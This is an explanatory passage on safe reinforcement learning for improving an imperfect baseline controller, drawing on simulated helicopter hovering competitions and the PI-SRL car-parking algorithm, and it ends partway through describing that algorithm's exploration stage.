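# Safely improving a working but imperfect controller in continuous control tasks

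## The problem of improving a controller that already works

A controller is a rule that sets what a machine does next, often many times a second. Many machines have a controller that keeps them safe but doesn't do the job well. The organisers of two reinforcement learning competitions, in 2008 and 2009, supplied such a controller for a simulated helicopter that had to hover at a fixed point in the wind. The controller never crashed the helicopter but could not consistently keep it near that point.

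Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results. It is an obvious but risky way to look for a better controller, because some of the actions the program might try would wreck the helicopter. Researchers have therefore worked for well over a decade on the narrower problem of starting from a working controller and improving it with as little damage as possible.

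### States, actions and returns

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the machine's situation at one moment. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) uses a hovering helicopter as one of its test tasks. The helicopter's state has 12 numbers, which cover position, orientation and the speeds of movement and rotation. An *action* is the list of numbers the controller sends back, four for the helicopter. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, so a controller is a policy.

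After each action the program receives a *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened. In hovering, the rewards are negative and become more negative as the helicopter strays from its target. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, up to 6,000 steps for the helicopter, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Some studies discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Since wind and noise make every episode different, learning algorithms usually optimize the *expected* return, the average over many episodes.

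An *error state* is a state that ends the episode with damage. García and Fernández count the helicopter as crashed when it is more than 20 metres from its target, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any main axis, tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation, or spins faster than two turns per second.

All these quantities are real numbers, so the learner can't simply try every action in every state and record what happens. Even if an engineer divided each of the 12 state numbers and 4 action numbers into only ten levels, there would be $10^{16}$ combinations, and trying each one once at ten actions a second would take about 32 million years. The learner therefore has to generalise. García and Fernández assume that nearby states have similar best actions, and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. This is reasonable most of the time for a smooth physical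 system, but it is least reliable close to an error state, where a slightly larger tilt can turn a recovery into a crash.

### Why ordinary exploration breaks machines

*Exploration* means taking actions whose outcome is uncertain in order to learn from them. The textbook method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. With ε at 5 per cent, a full helicopter episode would contain about 300 random actions. García and Fernández warn that this can crash the helicopter constantly. Researchers have used ε-greedy in simulation, where crashes do no damage. In the hovering experiments of *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), two learning algorithms used it, and their performance settled only after about 70,000 episodes.

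A machine can also be damaged without crashing. Random noise that changes independently at every step makes motors jerk back and forth, and *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, lists unsafe high-frequency torques and destructive vibrations among the results. One solution is to build a tougher machine. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot designed to withstand the wear of exploration and to be easy to repair. It learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of its own experience, but Lupu and colleagues caution that a cheaper version with plastic gears is more prone to wear and overheating. This solution isn't available for a helicopter. Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but Lupu and colleagues point out that effects such as overheating are difficult to model, so a policy may still have more to learn on the real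 machine.

Most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions" (García and Fernández, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). A learner that starts with no knowledge of the task has to visit a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad, so the natural remedy, a large negative reward for crashing, takes effect only after the learner has crashed.

García and Fernández ran into this problem when they tested a rival method, adapted from work by Geibel and Wysotzki in 2005. That method estimates the probability of ending in an error state from experience and weighs it against the return. In the hovering task, with most of the weight on avoiding risk, the learner needed around 3,000 episodes to form the estimate, and crashes became much rarer only after that. In a business simulation where the error state was bankruptcy, the company went bankrupt too seldom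 for the learner to form the estimate.

Penalties have another weakness, which has to do with their size. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that a designer who folds safety costs into the reward must tune their weights, and that the resulting policy may violate the safety limit anyway. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task made of states, actions and rewards.)

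### What the existing controller has to provide

An existing controller contains knowledge about danger that the learner would otherwise have to buy with crashes. The usual name for it is the *baseline policy*, though papers also call it the teacher, the baseline behaviour, the prior policy or the backup policy. García and Fernández make three assumptions about it:

- It can demonstrate the task safely, so that the learner can extract prior knowledge from the demonstrations.
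- It can advise in unfamiliar states, with actions that make an error state less likely and bring the machine back to familiar ground.
- Its performance is far from optimal.

The strongest demand on the controller, by far, is that it give advice in unfamiliar states. Its safety record covers only the states it visits itself, and exploration takes the machine to others. A controller that has held a helicopter nearly level for a thousand flights may have no good response to a steep bank, because it has never let the helicopter get into one. García and Fernández accept this limitation. They expect the baseline only to do better than a random choice, and they speak of reducing the frequency of catastrophic errors where it cannot prevent them. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require more of the baseline so that they can prove stronger results. It must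 stay within a safety limit under every model of the machine that is consistent with what the designers know beforehand.

The baseline's poor performance is part of the reason for learning at all. Allowing for it also makes the other assumptions easier to meet, since a cautious, mediocre controller is often much easier to build than a good one. The gap can be wide, as in the hovering task, where the baseline averaged a return of about −78,000 per episode and a near-optimal policy averaged about −13,900.

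### Four things called "safe"

Researchers use the words "safe" and "risk" for quite different quantities. In much of the older work that García and Fernández survey, risk is a property of the return. Some authors penalise the return's variance, while others judge a policy by its worst possible outcome. In an example by Heger that the survey reproduces, one policy returns 311 on average but 44 at worst, and another always returns 310, leaving aside a later reward that both share. An algorithm that maximises expected return picks the first policy, whereas a worst-case rule picks the second. But worst-case rules can be extremely pessimistic, as Gaskett found when testing one in a simulated world with a cliff.

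Variance is a poor guide to damage, because a helicopter that crashes at the same second of every flight has a return with no variance. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore defined risk as the probability of ending in an error state, which separates damage from variation in the return. The more recent survey by Kushwaha and colleagues treats explicit safety limits as the prevailing approach. It distinguishes limits that hold at every time step, limits on the probability of failure, limits on expected accumulated cost, and limits on risk measures such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The following four claims matter most for someone who wants to improve a working controller.

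Most people would take "safe" to mean **no error state during learning**. Some hardware needs this, since exceeding a motor's torque limit even once may damage it irreversibly. But it is very hard to guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which uses a statistical model to predict the machine's motion, provides safety only with high probability, because sensor noise, disturbances and the model's uncertainty can't be fully eliminated.

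**A low probability of an error state.** In symbols, the policy must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{the state stays safe at every step of the episode}) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that the designer picks. It matters a good deal whether $\delta$ applies to one episode or to the whole of learning. A 1 per cent chance of a crash in each episode sounds modest, but over 500 independent episodes it makes at least one crash 99.3 per cent likely.

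**Expected cost within a budget.** Here the designer defines a cost $c$ for undesirable events, separate from the reward, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $d$ is the *cost budget*. Wendl and colleagues use this definition and require the policy to meet it in every episode of learning, while they tolerate poor performance in the meantime. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of a collision. To see why, let the cost be 1 for each second that a drone spends outside its permitted zone, with no discounting. One policy strays for a single second on every flight. Another stays inside on 99 flights out of 100 and spends 100 seconds outside on the remaining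 one. Both average one second per flight and both meet a budget of 1, although the chance of straying on a given flight is 100 per cent for one and 1 per cent for the other.

The two limits are the same if the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, the crash ends the episode, and the designer does not discount the cost. With discounting, they differ. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the cost.

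**A return no worse than the baseline's.** This meaning comes from research on *safe policy improvement*, which mostly works from logged data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the condition as

$$\Pr\big(V^{\text{new}} \ge V^{\text{baseline}} - \zeta\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $V$ is the expected return and $\zeta$ is the loss that the user is willing to accept. An earlier paper, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), simply calls a policy safe if it is guaranteed to perform better than the baseline. The probability in the formula is easy to misread. It concerns the chance that limited data lead the algorithm to choose a worse policy, and has nothing to do with the chance of a crash on a given flight. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) calls the chance of returning a worse policy the mistake rate. The method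 in that paper falls back on the baseline's choice wherever it abstains from making its own, and it kept this kind of error at or below 5 per cent over more than 2,000 repeated experiments.

A policy can pass this test and still crash more often than the policy it replaces. Take two invented helicopter controllers:

| | Chance of a crash per flight | Return without a crash | Return with a crash | Expected return |
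|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | −100 | none occur | −100 |
| New policy | 1 in 100 | −20 | −1,000 | −29.8 |

The new policy hovers so much better on its 99 good flights that the one crash barely lowers its average return. Measured by return, it is a large and certain improvement, but the helicopter's owner, who used to lose none, now loses one in every hundred flights. A harsher crash penalty would make the old policy score higher, but only if a crash scored below −8,020, or below −80,020 if the new policy crashed once in a thousand flights. The designer has to choose the penalty before anyone knows how often the new policies will crash.

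### Nothing gained without deviation

A learner that always copies the baseline controller has the same safety and performance as the baseline. To do better, it has to take actions the baseline would not take, and nobody has observed the effects of those actions.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce this predicament to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome. Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any mistake. That assumption is false for a vehicle, which cannot undo a crash by driving well afterwards.

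Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, and by assuming that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that the learner's average performance then approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. This is a strong result, but it only guarantees that the learner catches up with the mentor, and the owner of a mediocre controller wants to do better than that controller. They mention earlier work by Kosoy in which the learner ends up performing optimally with a suboptimal mentor. There the mentor must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one, so the learner still relies on the mentor to know that the best action is safe. A fixed controller that never tries the better action cannot provide that knowledge.

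The remaining option is to deviate from the baseline a little at a time, staying close enough for it to help. García and Fernández's PI-SRL algorithm copies the baseline, adds random noise to the copied actions, and hands control back to the baseline in unfamiliar states. The amount of noise determines the risk. In a simulated parking task with no added noise, the car had no collisions but parked no better than the copied policy. A very small amount of noise brought a slight improvement, still without collisions. Total reward was highest with a hundred times that much noise, but there were an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts, or about one attempt in six. A further tenfold increase in noise made collisions far more frequent and reduced the total reward.

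## Simulated helicopters in the 2008 and 2009 reinforcement learning competitions

Entrants in the two helicopter competitions could draw on the idea, from a few years earlier, that a learner with recordings of acceptable flying may never need to explore on purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2005) proved a version of this in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an alternative to algorithms such as E³, which steer a machine towards states they have modelled badly until the model is accurate everywhere the machine can go, including, for a helicopter, the states just before a crash.

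### A teacher's flights in place of exploration

Abbeel and Ng's procedure is a loop:

1. Let a teacher fly the task several times. Record every state and action, and average the returns to estimate how good the teacher is.
2. Fit a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, to all the recordings so far.
3. Find a policy that does as well as possible, or nearly so, in the model.
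4. Fly that policy several times on the real machine. If its average return comes within a small margin of the teacher's, stop. Otherwise add the new recordings to the old ones and go back to step 2.

The teacher can be a person or a controller, and Abbeel and Ng don't assume that it flies well. For a margin $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, both chosen by the user, they prove that

$$\Pr\big(V^{\text{learned}} \ge V^{\text{teacher}} - \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

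where $V$ is the expected return on the real machine. They also prove that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the length of an episode, the size of the problem, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\delta$.

The proof shows why the loop has to end. Suppose a new policy flies clearly worse than the teacher. In the model it looked at least as good, since the search in step 3 could have picked the teacher's own policy. The model is accurate about the teacher, whose flights supplied plenty of data, so it must have been wrong about the new policy. That can only happen if the new policy took the helicopter into states that the model predicts badly. But the flight also recorded what happens in those states, and the model can be corrected only a limited number of times before it has no serious errors left. Failed test flights therefore supply the kind of data that E³ gathers through deliberate exploration.

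The theorem needs several assumptions. The designer must know the reward function, and the rewards must be bounded. The machine must either have finitely many states and actions or follow an equation of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A\,\varphi(x_t) + B\,u_t + \text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action. The designer supplies the function $\varphi$, which may be nonlinear, and the learner estimates the matrices $A$ and $B$ by regression. If the real machine doesn't fit the equation, the guarantee lapses. That is what happened to the competitors' models in 2009, when the wind began to change during flight.

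Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only relative to the teacher's performance, as in safe policy improvement. The theorem limits the number of unsuccessful test flights but does not rule out crashes, because a flight that destroys the helicopter counts the same as any other flight that has a low return and provides useful data.

Abbeel and Ng's argument that the loop is safer than E³ rests on experience. Their helicopter first crashed when a human pilot, exploring its limits, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. They had also flown many dozens of policies meant only to do the task well, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about like that. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one team and one kind of machine.

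The proof also requires far more demonstrations than have been needed in practice. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, a margin of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives more than ten trillion demonstrations. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) needed at most three rounds when they used the loop on a real helicopter.

The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* questioned step 3 because that step builds an approximate policy on top of an approximate model. The two errors can reinforce each other, because a search for high return in a faulty model tends to find the places where the model overestimates the return.

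### The hovering task

A helicopter pilot has four controls. Two of them tilt the plane of the main rotor, one forwards and backwards and the other sideways. The third changes the angle of the main rotor blades, and so the upward thrust. The fourth changes the angle of the tail rotor blades, and so the sideways thrust at the tail. The controls interact awkwardly. The tail rotor stops the body from spinning but also pushes it sideways, so a helicopter has to lean slightly to stay in one place.

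In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues had already trained a controller to hover a real helicopter, a 3.6-metre Yamaha worth about $70,000. They fitted a dynamics model to 339 seconds of a human pilot's flying and used it to tune a small neural network whose connections they had chosen by hand. The network kept the helicopter stable on its first flight and hovered it more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha.

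The competitions used a simulator based on flight data from the XCell Tempest, a radio-controlled helicopter. In *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters*, Koppejan and Whiteson describe the task and their entries in both years. An episode lasts ten minutes, or 6,000 control steps. The policy chooses an action 10 times a second, and the simulator updates the physics 100 times a second. The helicopter starts exactly on target, its sensors have no noise, and the reward at each step is minus the sum of the squared deviations from the target state.

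The episode ends early if the helicopter crosses any of the crash limits given earlier. The program then receives the worst possible reward for every remaining step. A policy that crashes immediately scores about −10 million, while a good policy may lose only a few hundred points per episode.

Papers on this simulator give different sizes for the state. García and Fernández count 12 numbers, whereas Koppejan and Whiteson give nine, the number of inputs to their neural networks. Both pairs use the same helicopter, and the dynamics model that Koppejan and Whiteson fit still has equations for all six velocities, three of movement and three of rotation, which it uses to calculate position and orientation.

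Wind made the competition hard. In 2008 it blew at a constant speed of up to 5 metres per second in either direction along each of two horizontal axes. Entrants received ten sample winds for practice, but the organisers did not reveal the details of how they generated them. The contest consisted of 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, each run with a new wind that the program could not observe directly. Rewards from all episodes counted, including episodes the program spent on learning.

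### The baseline policy as a seed for evolution

The organisers' baseline policy was a linear controller, in which each action was a weighted sum of the numbers describing the state. Koppejan and Whiteson used it as the starting point for *neuroevolution*, which searches for good neural networks by imitating natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of networks, uses each one to fly the helicopter for an episode, and scores it by its return. It then replaces poor networks with altered copies of better ones.

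To see how much the baseline helped, Koppejan and Whiteson compared four set-ups. Two used a single-layer network, which can only compute weighted sums, and two used a larger hand-designed network of the kind Ng and colleagues had flown. With each network, one set-up started from scratch and the other from the baseline. To copy the linear baseline into the larger network, they set the weights from its hidden units to its outputs to 1 or 0, so that it initially computed exactly what the baseline did. Evolution could then change the weights. They ran each set-up ten times on each of the ten practice winds.

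Starting from the baseline made evolution much faster. For the single-layer networks that was the only benefit, since both versions ended with nearly identical scores. The larger network did substantially better than the single-layer one when it started from the baseline. Its average score from scratch was the worst of all because a few runs got badly stuck, but most took longer and reached about the same level as the runs that started from the baseline.

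The search was still unsafe. Evolution needed tens of thousands of flights, and some of the networks it tried crashed the helicopter. Even when evolution starts from a good network, the networks derived from it can still crash. Koppejan and Whiteson could accept the crashes because they happened in the practice simulator before the contest, where they had no consequences.

For the contest itself, they used a very simple method. They evolved one specialised policy for each of the ten practice winds. At the start of every competition run, their program tried each policy for one episode, then used the best one for the remaining 990. Their entry won, and every rival accumulated at least a hundred times as much negative reward. Six entries completed the runs, and only one besides the winner never crashed. Dracopoulos and Effraimidis, in *Genetic programming for generalised helicopter hovering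 control*, later matched the winner's performance, and in some cases beat it, with a different evolutionary technique.

The method's safety depended on an earlier check that none of the specialised larger networks crashed in any of the ten practice winds. Their performance did fall by a factor of about ten in winds they had not evolved for. The single-layer networks often crashed when the wind changed, so trying them during the contest would have been reckless.

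### Fitting a model during the contest

Ten trial flights with the wrong policies were a noticeable disadvantage. After the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson got a method similar to Abbeel and Ng's loop to work. It used a *generic policy* in place of a human teacher. They had evolved this policy in still air, and it did not crash in the constant winds of the 2008 competition. After one flight with it, their program fitted a dynamics model to the data, evolved a new policy in the model and flew the new policy.

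The model's form came from earlier research on helicopters. For the forward speed $u$, for example, it was

$$u_{t+1} - u_t = C_u u_t + g_u + D_u + \text{noise},$$

where $g_u$ is the part of gravity that acts along the helicopter's forward axis, and $C_u$ and $D_u$ are constants to be estimated. The equation has no term for wind. But a hovering helicopter keeps roughly the same position and orientation, so a steady wind pushes it in a constant way, and $D_u$ can absorb the effect.

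Koppejan and Whiteson estimated the constants in three ways. They evolved the constants to predict either the total reward of an episode or the next state, and they also fitted them to the next state by ordinary linear regression. Regression gave the most useful models and was much faster, because it needs one pass through the data, while evolution needed about 2,000 evaluations.

A model learned from a single flight was unreliable, and the version that used one did worse than the competition winner. Another version refitted the model after every flight, using all the data so far, and evolved a new policy each time. It reliably had an accurate model within a few episodes, and it clearly beat the competition winner over 100 test winds.

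Abbeel and Ng's loop stops once the new policy roughly matches the teacher. Koppejan and Whiteson's stopped when the real helicopter did at least as well as the model had predicted for the new policy. This difference matters for anyone with a poor baseline, because the learner could keep improving long after it had overtaken the policy it began with.

### The hybrid method and its crash

In 2009 the organisers made the wind vary over time. It now followed a sine wave whose strength, frequency, phase and average differed from run to run, and again they kept the formula secret until afterwards. Both of the earlier methods suffered. In 80 trial runs on the practice winds, the method that tried out ready-made policies crashed about 10 per cent of the time. The method that kept refitting a model had no crashes, but its model assumed a constant wind, and its policies averaged −448 per episode.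 The ready-made policies averaged −216 when they didn't crash. (These figures are not directly comparable with the returns from García and Fernández quoted earlier.)

Koppejan and Whiteson therefore combined the two. At the start of each run, their hybrid method went through the following steps:

1. Fly one episode with each of two specialised policies, chosen in advance because they had never crashed in any of the other practice winds.
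2. Fit a dynamics model to the data from both flights.
3. Run evolution three separate times in that model, because a single run doesn't always produce a good policy, and fly each of the three results for one episode.
4. Keep whichever of the five policies scored best and use it for the rest of the run.

Steps 3 and 4 were risky because a policy evolved in a faulty model might crash on its trial flight, or fly well once and crash later. In informal tests, this happened about 0.5 per cent of the time.

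So they added a safeguard. Ten times a second, the program checked whether any component of position, velocity or rotation rate was outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. This range is narrow, since a crash requires 20 for position, 5 for velocity or about 12.6 for rotation rate. If any component was outside the range, the generic policy took over. The program then discarded the policy that had caused the trouble and evolved a replacement in the model. The safeguard prevented one crash during 80 practice runs.

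In the competition, the hybrid method had the best score in 19 of the 20 runs. Its closest rival, the entry of Martín H. and de Lope's team from Madrid, accumulated 85 per cent more negative reward over the first 19 runs. The hybrid's team lost first place because of a single crash in the third episode of the twentieth run, while the hybrid was testing the first policy evolved from the model. The safeguard detected the danger and switched to the generic policy, which failed to stabilise the helicopter.

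Under the scoring rules, a single flight could outweigh thousands of others. A controller scoring −216 per episode would lose about 4.3 million points over the contest's 20,000 episodes, less than half the penalty for an immediate crash.

Koppejan and Whiteson then ran further tests to see whether they had been unlucky. The hybrid method crashed in 1 per cent of runs, compared with 2.67 per cent for the method that only tried ready-made policies. A 1 per cent rate gives about an 18 per cent chance of at least one crash in 20 runs, so they had been somewhat unlucky. But the hybrid's overall score in these tests was still worse than the winner's score in the competition, and they concluded that the result was not a fluke.

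In the runs that ended in crashes, they found that the alarm had worked, usually well before the crash. They suspected the generic policy that then took over. Evolution had selected it for hovering accurately in still air, which is a different skill from rescuing a helicopter already drifting fast in a gust. The policy had never crashed in practice, but the practice winds had been too easy to reveal the difference.

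To test this explanation, they replaced the generic policy with the organisers' baseline, which hovered less accurately but had been designed purely for robustness. The modified method didn't crash in any of 300 runs, and its overall score roughly matched the winner's. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because even with no crashes in 300 runs, the true crash rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, the same as before the change. The improvement in score was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

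The generic policy's clean record in ordinary flight was weak evidence of how well it would work as a backup, because a backup takes over only when something has gone wrong.

### Tiny changes to several safe policies

The method that won in 2009 also used evolution, but its population evolved during the contest. In the abstract of *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Martín H. and de Lope (2009) describe an evolutionary method they developed for the 2008 competition to find a near-optimal neural controller. Every network in the population had to fly in an episode that counted towards the score, so a bad network could lose the contest.

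Martín H. and de Lope limited this risk in two ways. As García and Fernández explain, the initial population contained several baseline policies, including the organisers' own. The two operations that produce new networks could also make only tiny changes to the initial policies. These operations were *mutation*, which changes a network's weights at random, and *crossover*, which combines the weights of two parents.

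The reasoning is that a network's actions vary smoothly with its weights, so a slightly altered copy of a safe policy will do nearly the same thing in every state. Crossover needs the restriction as much as mutation does, because a blend of two safe controllers can be unstable. Starting from several baselines gives evolution more than one safe region to search, which partly makes up for the small steps.

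Small changes to the weights can still cause large changes in the outcome. Over 6,000 steps, slight differences in the actions can add up, and a policy that only just recovered from a gust may no longer recover. In 2008 the Madrid team's entry kept pace with the eventual winner for about the first third of the contest, but it crashed three times and finished fourth. The updated 2009 version got through even the wind that crashed the hybrid.

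It is hard to say what made the difference. The winning program's behaviour depended on network weights from an improvised training process before the contest. The team shared its code but could not supply the weights or enough detail to repeat the training, so Koppejan and Whiteson could not test the program further. It completed its 20 runs in 2009 without a crash, but a program that crashed in 1 per cent of runs would do the same about four times in five. García and Fernández later compared the evolutionary method with PI-SRL on the same task and found that it crashed significantly more than PI-SRL.

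Koppejan and Whiteson also concluded that, with only 20 runs and such a heavy penalty, a policy that scores worse on average but varies less can have a better chance of winning. How cautious to be therefore depends on the number of runs. The Madrid entry won the competition despite losing 19 of the 20 runs.

### When the whole helicopter varies

In both competitions, the wind changed from run to run but the helicopter stayed the same. That made it possible to find a policy that was safe in every run, and all the methods described so far relied on having one. Koppejan and Whiteson designed a harder version of the task to see what would happen without such a policy. They removed the wind and instead varied 12 constants in the equations of motion, including those that determine how strongly the helicopter responds to its controls. They drew each constant from a bell curve centred on its usual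 value, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of that value.

No single policy can reliably fly all of these helicopters. The learner still needs a first flight to collect data for its model, but that flight is now dangerous. At best, it can use the policy that would crash the fewest of the possible helicopters.

Finding such a policy requires many flights, even in simulation. One flight on one random helicopter is a poor measure of a policy, because a poor policy may be tested on an easy helicopter and a good one on a helicopter that is nearly impossible to fly. When Koppejan and Whiteson scored each candidate on a single flight, evolution made poor progress. With two flights per candidate, it improved for a while and then stalled. Good results required at least five.

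They saved some of this effort with *selection races*, a technique for giving more flights to the candidates that are hard to tell apart. Each generation had 50 candidates, of which 20 would become parents of the next. After every round of flights, the program computed a confidence interval for each candidate's average return. It accepted a candidate once its interval lay entirely above those of at least 30 others, and rejected it once its interval lay entirely below those of at least 20 others. Only the undecided candidates flew again, up to ten flights each.

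The rare, enormous crash penalties also made it hard to compute useful confidence intervals. A standard formula, the Hoeffding bound, assumes nothing about the distribution of returns except that they lie within a known range, which is about 10 million points for this task. After ten flights, a 95 per cent interval would extend about 4.3 million points either side of the average, far too wide to distinguish two policies that seldom crash. Koppejan and Whiteson used narrower intervals that assume a normal distribution. They acknowledged that this assumption doesn't necessarily hold for these returns, but the method worked well in practice.

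They then compared three ways of choosing the policy for the first flight, with 100 runs of the full learning method for each. Policies from the selection races gave significantly better results than a policy evolved only for the standard helicopter. Policies scored on a fixed five flights were barely better than that policy after 500,000 evaluations, and occasional crashes still made their results erratic.

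All of this required Koppejan and Whiteson to know the distribution the helicopters came from, which they had chosen themselves. After extensive trials, they set its spread so that the task would be too hard for a policy evolved on single flights, but repeated testing could still find a usable policy.

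## Car parking: copying the baseline, then exploring around it

The helicopter teams changed a whole policy at a time and flew it for an episode to evaluate it. PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) instead adjusts one action in one state, and checks at every step whether the current state is familiar. If it isn't, PI-SRL hands control to a backup. Koppejan and Whiteson's hybrid also switches to a backup, but PI-SRL doesn't need an engineer to decide in advance which positions or speeds should trigger the switch. García and Fernández tested it on four simulated tasks. Parking a car is the easiest to follow, because three numbers describe the car and one controls it.

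### The parking task

Car parking is a toy task. Cichosz (1995), in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, used an early version to compare settings of a learning method, and wrote that the task was not meant to simulate any real-world problem. The learner could drive straight on, turn left or turn right. It started with no knowledge of driving, and there was no limit on how often it could hit the walls.

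In García and Fernández's version, the steering is continuous, an obstacle stands between the car and the garage, and the learner has a safe baseline policy to start from. The state consists of the position of the car's centre, $x$ and $y$, in metres, and its heading $\psi$, in radians. Every trial starts at $x=4$, $y=4$ and $\psi=0.26$, and the centre of the garage is at $x=22.5$, $y=13.5$. The car moves at a constant speed, so the only action is the steering, a number $a$ between −1 and 1. The motion equations are

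$$\psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+\frac{v\tau}{l/2}\tan(\phi a_t),$$
$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v\tau\cos\psi_{t+1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v\tau\sin\psi_{t+1},$$

where $v=1$ metre per second is the speed, $\tau=0.5$ seconds is the length of a step, $l=4$ metres is the length of the car, and $\phi=0.78$ radians is the largest steering angle.

Suppose the first action is $a=0.5$. The steering angle is $0.78\times0.5=0.39$ radians, and its tangent is 0.411. Multiplying the tangent by $0.5/2=0.25$ gives a heading change of 0.103 radians, which makes the new heading 0.363 radians, or about 21 degrees. The car moves half a metre in that direction, to $x=4.467$ and $y=4.177$.

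The learner loses 0.1 points for each step and 1 point for hitting a wall or the obstacle, which also ends the trial. Once the car is entirely inside the garage, the learner receives up to 10 points, with the full amount for a car exactly in the centre. García and Fernández added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action and every reward, so the same steering produces a slightly different path each time. Their baseline policy takes the long way round, above the obstacle, and averages 4.75 points per trial.

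### Copying the baseline

PI-SRL stores its policy as a *case base*, a list of cases. Each case holds a state, the action to take there, and an estimate $V$ of the return that follows. To choose an action, the program finds the stored state nearest to the current one and repeats its action. It measures nearness by ordinary straight-line distance,

$$d(s,s')=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (s_j-s'_j)^2},$$

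with one term for each number in the state.

This only makes sense if the task is smooth, and García and Fernández make two assumptions about smoothness. The first, that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, holds very well on open ground in the parking task. Two cars 10 centimetres apart, with the same heading and steering, stay exactly 10 centimetres apart until one of them hits something. The second, that nearby states have similar best actions, fails in front of the obstacle, where the best action flips from steering left to steering right. Averaging the actions of several neighbours there might send the car straight into the obstacle. PI-SRL avoids averaging by copying a single neighbour, but a car midway between two routes could still copy a left turn at one step and a right turn at the next.

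A state is *known* if a stored state lies within a set distance θ of it, and *unknown* otherwise. The risk function is a yes-or-no version of the same idea:

$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(García and Fernández's definitions make a state at a distance of exactly θ both known and risky, but this slip hardly matters when distances are real numbers.) The formula doesn't include walls, collisions or rewards. García and Fernández consider this an advantage because the learner can use the function without first visiting error states or estimating their probability.

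The obvious way to fill the case base is to store every state and action while the baseline runs. In the parking task, a copy built from 50 recorded trials drove about as well as the baseline. But when García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 helicopter flights, the copy crashed continually.

They attribute the failure to an accumulation of small errors. Each stored action is used in every state that is closer to its case than to any other, and in most of those states the baseline would do something slightly different. The difference pushes the machine a little off course, to a state where the nearest case is further away and its action fits less well. These errors have a few dozen steps to build up in a parking trial, compared with 6,000 in a helicopter flight.

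Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's error when it runs the machine can be exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the recorded data. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself, and even when the teacher's and copy's actions vary smoothly with the state. For unstable systems, they constructed problems on which every method that learns from recordings alone suffers this growth. These are worst cases, and the paper also proves that simple copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states.

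PI-SRL's first stage isn't limited to recordings, because it consults the baseline while the copy is driving:

1. Start with an empty case base.
2. At each step, find the stored state nearest to the current state.
3. If the current state is known, take the stored action.
4. If it is unknown, take the baseline's action and store the state and action as a new case, with a value of 0 for the time being.
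5. If the case base exceeds its size limit, delete the cases that the program has used least.

The baseline's advice therefore covers the states that the copy reaches, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. In the parking task, the baseline supplied every action at first. After 40 to 50 trials, almost every action came from the case base, and the copy earned nearly the same return as the baseline. García and Fernández show two runs of this stage, and neither had a collision.

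### Exploring around the copy

The second stage tries to improve on the copied actions. First the program needs a value for each case. It lets the copy drive for a number of trials, notes the return that follows the first use of each case in a trial, and averages. Then it starts to explore. Each trial goes as follows:

1. In a known state, take the nearest case's action plus random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
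2. In an unknown state, take the baseline's action without noise, and continue until the car is back in a known state.
3. When the trial ends, give each unknown state a value equal to the return that followed it.
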